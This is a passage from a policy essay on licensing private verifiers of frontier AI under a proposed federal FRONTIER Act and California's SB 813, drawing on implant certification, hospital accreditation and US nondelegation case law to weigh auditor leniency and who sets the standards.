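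The certification of PIP breast implants is the closest case to a licensed verifier. In the European Union, a "notified body" is an organization, usually private, that a government authorizes to certify products such as medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, whose certificate is valid throughout the EU. PIP, a French company, hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its implants, but secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. At least 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants, and a British government review found that they ruptured about twice as often as other brands.

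TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or tested the implants. Its main job was to review PIP's design documents and quality system, and PIP hid the evidence of fraud. French government inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

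The case also shows a danger in Hadfield and Clark's hope that one private regulator could serve several countries. French patients relied on an inspection company that German authorities had approved and supervised, but the fraud took place in a French factory, so each government could easily assume that the other was watching.

After PIP went bankrupt, victims looked for someone else to sue. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. A law that creates AI verifiers should specify in advance when they are liable to victims.

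The EU's newer rules require inspectors to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. They also made it harder to become a notified body. Only about 20 organizations had qualified when the rules took effect in 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old system. The EU later extended its deadlines, partly because of this shortage. Strict licensing can therefore delay the inspections it is meant to improve, and it could do so under the FRONTIER Act.

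### Hospital accreditation, a qualified success

American hospitals must meet federal safety standards to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. A hospital can ask state inspectors to check it or choose and pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission. This arrangement has lasted since the 1960s, and many people treat accreditation as a mark of quality.

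US hospitals can choose and pay a private inspector to accredit them instead of being reviewed by state inspectors. In 2018, Lam and colleagues compared the two groups in the BMJ, using data on more than 4 million Medicare patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals also tend to be larger and better equipped, which could affect their death rates. The comparison doesn't show that accreditation saves lives, but it gives no sign that private inspection is worse than public inspection.

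In another study, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined patient deaths around unannounced Joint Commission inspections. Of patients admitted during the inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff were more careful while inspectors were present and that the effect faded when they left. An AI developer might likewise follow its security rules more closely while an IVO was on site, which is a reason to prefer continuous or surprise access to a scheduled annual visit.

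The strongest part of the system is that the government rechecks the accreditors. State inspectors visit a sample of hospitals soon after the Joint Commission does. In a 2004 report, the Government Accountability Office examined 500 of these repeat inspections. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those. Some of the problems may have arisen between the two visits, but most were probably there when the Joint Commission visited.

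At the time, federal law gave the Joint Commission a special status that Medicare officials couldn't take away, however badly it performed. Congress ended that status in a 2008 law. Rechecking had exposed the weakness, but officials also needed the power to act on what they found.

### Few clients, changing models and rare disasters

Some of these lessons apply directly to frontier AI. A licensing office can repeat a sample of an IVO's tests, make unannounced visits and examine the IVO's methods. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model. A second team can run the same test on that copy months later, and any large difference in the results would need an explanation.

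Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor had little reason to please a particular factory in the hope of working for it again. With five developers and two or three IVOs, each IVO would expect to inspect the same developers repeatedly and would have more reason to please them, though random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a strict IVO. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inspectors in a small market may care more about their reputation for accuracy, but they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without government oversight. The rating agencies are the obvious example of reputation failing to keep inspectors accurate.

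A small market also makes reforms hard to test. Researchers could compare hundreds of factories under two systems, but they couldn't learn much by splitting five AI developers into two groups. They could instead experiment on the verifiers, for example by giving several teams the same models with planted faults and randomly varying how the teams are paid.

A more serious difference is that AI changes rapidly. Gujarat had a fixed limit for airborne particles, and auditors and engineers measured the particles the same way. If an IVO uses an outdated test for biological risks, a second team that repeats the test will get the same misleading result. In this respect AI resembles the mortgage market, where agencies misjudged new kinds of loans. Rechecking would therefore have to include tests the first IVO hadn't tried, and the licensing office would need people who could design them.

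The hardest problem is that catastrophes are rare. Gujarat's engineers could expose a false reading within weeks, and hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to detect small differences in death rates. But inflated mortgage ratings looked accurate while house prices rose, and then thousands of them failed at almost the same time. A lenient AI verifier could also have a clean record for years. Gujarat's reforms would give it good reasons to report its measurements honestly, but no one can take a second measurement to check its estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

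## Whether private bodies may write the safety standards

Rechecking an inspector's work can show whether the inspector applied a test honestly, but not whether the test was any good. Under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the organization that assesses a developer also proposes the methods it will use. Critics' political objection to this is that decisions about how much danger the public should accept belong to people whom voters can remove. Their legal objection is that the US Constitution limits how much power the government can hand to private parties. Their practical objection is that a body that writes its own test can write one that its clients will pass.

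Answering one of these objections may do little to answer the others. For example, an official who approves every verifier's methods after a quick look might satisfy a court, but voters would gain very little control.

### Two verifiers, one model and opposite verdicts

Hadfield and Clark believe that societies should weigh the gains from AI against its risks through law and politics, which are accountable to citizens. They would have the government set the outcome and let private regulators choose only the methods. The FRONTIER Act appears to follow this plan, since Congress would require that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But this test is so broad that the verifier would still make much of the political choice.

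Suppose a developer builds a model that helps scientists design drugs, and two licensed IVOs examine it. They agree about all the evidence. The model should save 3,000 lives through new treatments over its years of use. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives. One IVO passes the model and the other fails it. The table shows several ways this could happen.

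| How the IVO counts | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every benefit and treats all deaths alike | 3,000 | 1,000 | Pass |
| Includes only benefits that existing models wouldn't provide | 500 | 1,000 | Fail |
| Includes only lives saved in the next five years | 800 | 1,000 | Fail |
| Gives deaths in a pandemic four times the usual weight | 3,000 | 4,000, after weighting | Fail |

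None of these methods contains a technical mistake. An IVO might give pandemic deaths extra weight because a pandemic would also overwhelm hospitals and perhaps bring down governments. Another might count all deaths equally. More laboratory work wouldn't show which of them was right, but better evidence might at least reduce a disagreement about the 1 in 10,000 figure.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO may not count the risk from information that people can already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than an AI model. Both IVOs would therefore have to ignore biology that the model merely repeats from a textbook. But the bill has no matching rule for benefits, so an IVO could still count medical benefits that patients would have received without the model.

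The public standard rules out some verifiers, such as one that ignored medical benefits or refused to consider unlikely disasters. It doesn't specify how the remaining verifiers should weigh those benefits against those risks. If the Under Secretary licensed both IVOs in the example, the developer could hire the one that would pass its model, and a private company would have made the choice that Hadfield and Clark reserve for government. Their design has the same weakness whenever the government sets a loose goal. For instance, they would allow a government to require a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars, and someone would still have to decide what rate is reasonable.

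Defenders can point out that private bodies already make judgments like this. Before researchers test a new drug on people in the United States, an institutional review board must find that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Some of these boards are companies that charge the drug's maker for the review, and boards sometimes disagree about the same study. But people who caught an engineered disease, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, would not have agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to leave less of the decision to a private board.

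A government can set a more precise goal even for rare disasters. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a goal that, for a typical person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Engineers still had to work out how to estimate the risk, but they didn't have to decide how much was acceptable.

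A similar rule for AI would make the two IVOs agree. If the rule set a maximum chance of 1 in 100,000 for a pandemic, both would fail the drug model. If it required them to count every benefit and treat all deaths alike, both would pass it. People could object to either rule, but they would know who was responsible for it.

The Under Secretary could write such a rule without a new law. The bill requires minimum standards for assessments, and all regulations under it must go through the normal federal procedure of publishing a draft and taking public comments. Instead of trying to predict every disagreement, the office could give all the licensed IVOs the same evidence and compare their verdicts. Where the verdicts differed because of the IVOs' values rather than their science, the office could write a rule.

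### What the federal courts allow

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving private parties government power without supervising how they use it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that private parties may still help, as long as they work under a federal agency that has authority over them. The doctrine rests partly on the separation of powers and partly on the constitutional right to due process, which limits the government's ability to let businesses regulate their rivals.

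The legal question goes back to a 1930s coal law that let the largest producers and the mine workers agree on wages and hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission had the final say and could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

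Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, was harder to classify as public or private. A 2008 law had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write performance standards that affected the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak uses. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that Amtrak was a private company and couldn't share this power. The Supreme Court set aside that decision in 2015, holding that Amtrak counted as part of the government because Congress had created it and defined its mission, and the government controlled its board and, in practice, its budget.

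In 2016 the appeals court struck down the law again, because Amtrak had a financial interest in the standards and an arbitrator could impose them over the agency's objection. Two years later the court removed the arbitrator and let the rest of the law stand, since Amtrak could no longer set standards without the agency's consent. An IVO would count as private under the Supreme Court's reasoning, because Congress wouldn't create it or control its board. But the later rulings suggest that even a self-interested body may help write standards if a public agency can reject them.

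The closest comparison to a licensed verifier is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress let write national rules on doping and track safety in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules.

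Courts upheld the private rule-writing once the FTC could overrule it. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit explained that it had objected only to the FTC's inability to overrule the private body, not to that body proposing rules. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had already accepted the change. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the Sixth Circuit's test, under which a private body acts unlawfully if it "creates the law or retains full discretion over any regulations".

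The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The racing authority can investigate, fine and sue people without asking the FTC first. The FTC can cancel a fine later, but the fine normally takes effect at once, and the accused may settle to avoid further trouble. The Fifth Circuit ruled that this later review isn't enough. The Sixth Circuit thought it was, partly because the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to get permission before it acts. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) notes that the Fifth Circuit's ruling was its third in the same litigation. Requests for the Supreme Court to review cases from both circuits were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

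The Supreme Court's most recent decision in this area, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), took a permissive view of private bodies that help agencies. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise struggle to get it. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these estimates to set the payments. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court answered that private recommendations are allowed if they "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

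### A federal license under these rulings

The FRONTIER Act would probably survive a challenge to the way IVOs write their standards. An IVO couldn't begin work until the Under Secretary had found every element of its plan adequate. The Under Secretary could also set minimum requirements that override an IVO's preferences, which is close to the power that allowed the horse-racing rules to survive a challenge.

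The breadth of the benefit-risk test is unlikely to be a legal problem either. Congress can give power to a federal official as long as it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the official's decisions, and the Supreme Court has accepted instructions as vague as setting "fair and equitable" prices. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also rejected the theory that a broad grant of power to an agency and the agency's use of a private helper, each lawful separately, could be unlawful together. So Congress could lawfully pass a test that lets two IVOs reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, though the political objection would remain.

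The plan's provisions for change are weaker. Each applicant must explain how it will keep its benchmarks and methods up to date, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to get approval for each update. If an IVO replaced its biological test a year after getting its license and told no one, the new test would be in use without any official's approval. The Under Secretary could fix this by requiring approval of important changes, perhaps within 30 days so that the tests don't fall behind the models. This gap alone probably wouldn't lead a court to strike down the whole law, since someone who challenges a law on its face must show that it is invalid in every situation.

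The bill gives private bodies less enforcement power than the horse-racing law does. An IVO couldn't fine a developer or stop a release. If a developer refused to hand over records, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would decide whether to seek a penalty, and only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. The Under Secretary should keep this division of power when writing the rules on mandatory corrective action. A rule that made developers obey every recommendation from their IVO would give a private opinion the force of an order. It would be safer for an official to review the recommendation and then issue the order.

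Hadfield and Clark's full design is more open to legal challenge because their private regulators could both write rules and collect fines. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a public official would probably have to approve each fine before it took effect. Their comparison with FINRA, the private body that regulates securities brokers, has been less reassuring since 2024, when a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court found that the firm would probably win its argument that expulsion without prior review gave a private body too much power.

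*Carter Coal* also bears on who may own or fund a verifier. An ordinary IVO doesn't compete with the developers it assesses. But if a leading developer owned an IVO that assessed a smaller rival, the rival could object that a competitor was regulating it. The same objection would arise if Congress let a group of established AI companies write binding standards for newcomers. Rules requiring verifiers to be independent therefore protect the scheme in court as well as improving the verifiers' reports.

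### The 2025 bill under California law

The separation-of-powers part of the federal nondelegation doctrine doesn't limit how a state legislature delegates its own power, although the US Constitution's due process guarantee still applies. California's courts separately require the legislature to resolve the fundamental policy questions itself and to provide safeguards against abuse when it lets someone else decide the rest.

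In the leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), voters in the city of Alhambra had proposed a law that would pay the city's firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. The California Supreme Court rejected opponents' argument that this would let outsiders set Alhambra's wages. It reasoned that Alhambra would have made the basic decision, and that Los Angeles had no reason to abuse its influence because it would have to pay any excessive wage to its own firefighters too.

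Los Angeles had a reason not to set wages too high, because it would lose money. An MRO with paying clients lacks that restraint and could gain clients by setting its standards too low. A later case, *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971), is closer to this situation. A California appeals court struck down a forestry law that had let timber owners control the state's logging rules without adequate standards or safeguards.

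The first version of SB 813 to include MROs, from March 2025, would have been vulnerable to a similar challenge. It required the attorney general to decide whether an MRO's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but didn't define what was acceptable or let the attorney general modify the plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the attorney general would also have considered whether an applicant had an adequate plan "to develop measurable standards". An MRO might therefore have written the actual standards after it was designated, without government approval.

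Developers couldn't easily have complained, because they could choose whether to seek a certificate. Accident victims would have had a grievance, because they would have had no say in MRO standards that could have defeated their claims in court. A coalition of three advocacy groups made much the same point when it objected that the bill would privatize the government's authority. It wanted clear, enforceable definitions before legislators delegated such decisions to anyone.

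The state could have reasonably argued that the legislature kept some control, since the attorney general, an elected official, could have turned down bad applicants and revoked designations. The amendments of May 2025 would have strengthened this argument by requiring the attorney general to write minimum requirements for the plans, with advice from stakeholders. No court decided the matter, because the legislature dropped the liability protection. The law that Newsom signed leaves little to challenge, because no developer has to obey an IVO and courts can decide how much weight to give an audit.

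### Writing a test that clients will pass

The practical objection applies even if a private standard is lawful. An IVO that wants to keep its clients doesn't have to falsify a result if it can choose the test and the limit for passing it. Suppose its biological test measures how much each of three clients' models improves a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, and the improvements are 5, 8 and 12 percentage points. A limit of 10 points would fail the third client, and a limit of 15 would pass all three. If experts consider both limits defensible, nobody could prove that the IVO chose 15 to please the third client.

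The designs differ in how far they let an IVO make this choice alone.

| | MRO bill, March 2025 | SB 813 as enacted | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the methods? | MRO | IVO | IVO |
| Who approves them? | Attorney general, by approving the MRO's plan | State agency, as part of the IVO's application | Under Secretary, who must find every element of the plan adequate |
| Can the government demand better ones? | Only by rejecting the plan | Yes, by raising its criteria for IVOs | Yes, through minimum requirements for assessments |
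| Who advises the government? | The bill names nobody | Working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies | Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks |
| What must an IVO or developer disclose? | Combined results, in a yearly report to the state | A summary of the IVO's methods, in a yearly report to the state | The methods used in each assessment, in a redacted public report |

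Approval by the licensor is the most direct reply to this objection, and the FRONTIER Act has the strongest version. An official could ask why the limit was 15 and refuse the license if the answer was weak. The official should also make the IVO fix its limit before it sees any client's results, so that it can't test all three models first and then choose the limit.

Planted faults and the other ways to measure an IVO's skill described earlier wouldn't catch a lenient pass mark. An IVO could measure a 12-point improvement perfectly and still be too willing to accept it. To detect that, the government would have to compare different IVOs' limits, which is easy if it has all their plans on file.

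Another remedy is to let rival verifiers use the same test. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognizes private laboratories that certify electrical equipment. Underwriters Laboratories wrote many of the standards, but competing laboratories can certify products against them. A lenient standard wouldn't help Underwriters Laboratories win clients from its rivals, because they could apply it too. An AI licensing office could similarly let every IVO use any approved test. IVOs would then have less reason to spend money inventing better tests, unless users of a test had to pay its inventor a fee.

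In the summer of 2026, California considered taking the choice of standards away from verifiers. The version of SB 813 described in *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) would have had a public commission write the standards. Two of its seven members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would have been an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the attorney general or a delegate, and the president of the state's accountancy board or a delegate. Independent experts could have submitted drafts of the more demanding standards. A verifier with a good test could therefore still have proposed it, which would have kept much of the benefit of outside expertise, but the commission would have decided whether to adopt it. The legislature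 dropped the commission in August.

### Can the public read the standard?

The U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish an IVO's plan or ask for comments on it, so the public may be unable to judge the standard the plan sets. People would learn about the IVO's methods from its assessment reports, after the developer had removed trade secrets and anything that might endanger public safety or expose its safeguards. Federal and participating state officials could challenge redactions that went too far, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule. Outside scientists and rival IVOs would have no right to challenge them.

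California's law requires the agency to post the state's own criteria online, but it is less open about the IVOs' methods. Each IVO must summarize its methods in a yearly report to the agency and the legislature, but GovBuddy's copy of the law does not expressly require the report to be published. Under the earlier version, the commission would have posted its standards on a public website, with the date of each revision and the state law to which each standard applied.

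The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a related question in 2024. Under EU law, companies can often show that a product is safe by following a "harmonised standard", which a private standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal materials, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four of these standards, three on toys and one on tests for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies.

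The court ruled on March 5, 2024 that the Commission should have released the harmonised standards. It reasoned that these standards are part of EU law because following one has legal consequences, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. This public interest outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court didn't decide that the standards had no copyright, so the ruling gives people a right to obtain copies from the Commission but not necessarily a right to republish them.

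American law has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed Public.Resource.Org to post free copies of private standards that agencies had made part of their regulations. Neither ruling would clearly cover an IVO's plan, because under the FRONTIER Act the plan would be part of a license application, not part of a regulation. Yet a developer's duty to respond to criticism would depend on how its IVO applied that plan. The European court reasoned that when a private standard has legal consequences, the people it affects should be able to read it, and that reasoning is persuasive here too.

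In California, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit as relevant if it followed a standard "identified" under SB 813. The injured person might be able to demand a copy of the standard during the lawsuit, but it would be better for the public to see it earlier, while there is still time to point out its faults.

An IVO has good reasons not to publish everything. A developer that knew the exact questions in a biological test could train its model to refuse those and little else. Some of the questions might also help a terrorist. Schools deal with the first problem by publishing the syllabus but not the exam. An IVO could likewise publish the dangers it tests for, its general method, the pass mark and the reasons for choosing that mark. It would show the questions only to the government and other licensed IVOs.

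### Borrowed standards, expert panels and good results

Governments routinely use standards written by private bodies. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical. TechNet, a technology trade group, told California's legislators that the state's Air Resources Board and Department of Motor Vehicles had worked successfully with bodies such as ISO. So a standard isn't illegitimate just because a private organization wrote it.

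But the comparison helps an IVO less than it seems to. A consensus body normally needs agreement among companies, users and experts with different interests, while an IVO would write its methods alone and then apply them to its own clients. Also, when a federal agency makes a private standard part of its regulations, it adopts a particular edition, usually after asking for public comments, and has to decide again if the private body revises the standard. This is slow, and ISO's standards typically take about three years to write in the first place. Frontier AI may need new tests every few months, which is the best argument for letting IVOs write them. It is also a good argument for a quick government review of each change, because frequent changes can quickly make a test lenient.

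Expert panels could help with that review. The FRONTIER Act would have them advise on granting and revoking licenses, and the federal law on advisory committees would probably require a fair balance of viewpoints. Biologists on a panel could explain whether a test would miss a dangerous kind of help from an AI model, but they would have no special authority on whether 3,000 lives saved by new drugs justify a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic. An accountable official should make decisions like that, with advice from experts.

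California gradually gave experts a smaller role. In March 2025, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney promised that independent panels of experts and academics would devise the standards. By September 2026, his office described working groups that would provide input while the state identified standards. The change is better politically because a public agency keeps the final decision. But the law guarantees seats only to AI safety experts and to engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may consult consumer groups and unions "as appropriate" but doesn't have to include them. If the engineers outnumbered everyone else, the standards might require little more than what their companies already did.

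Another reply is that people will accept private standards if they work. Few Americans care who wrote the safety standard for their toaster, because toasters rarely catch fire. This argument is sensible for products that fail often enough for the failures to be counted, but much weaker for engineered pandemics, where a bad standard could look successful for decades. People may also disagree about what counts as a good result, and a standard's record can't settle that dispute. If the drug model saved 3,000 lives and caused no pandemic, the IVO that failed it could still reasonably argue that the risk hadn't been worth taking.

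The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The FRONTIER Act addresses the first concern fairly well, since it would require IVOs to examine a developer's internal use of its models as well as its products. It addresses the second poorly because its standard ignores harms that build up through many smaller incidents.

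The March 2025 version of SB 813 did worst on the third concern, since a private standard could have taken away victims' right to compensation. The enacted law avoids this, but neither it nor the FRONTIER Act contains the clear definition of acceptable risk that the coalition wanted. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could still add one by regulation before licensing the first IVO. California's agency could similarly include one in the criteria it must publish before designating anyone.
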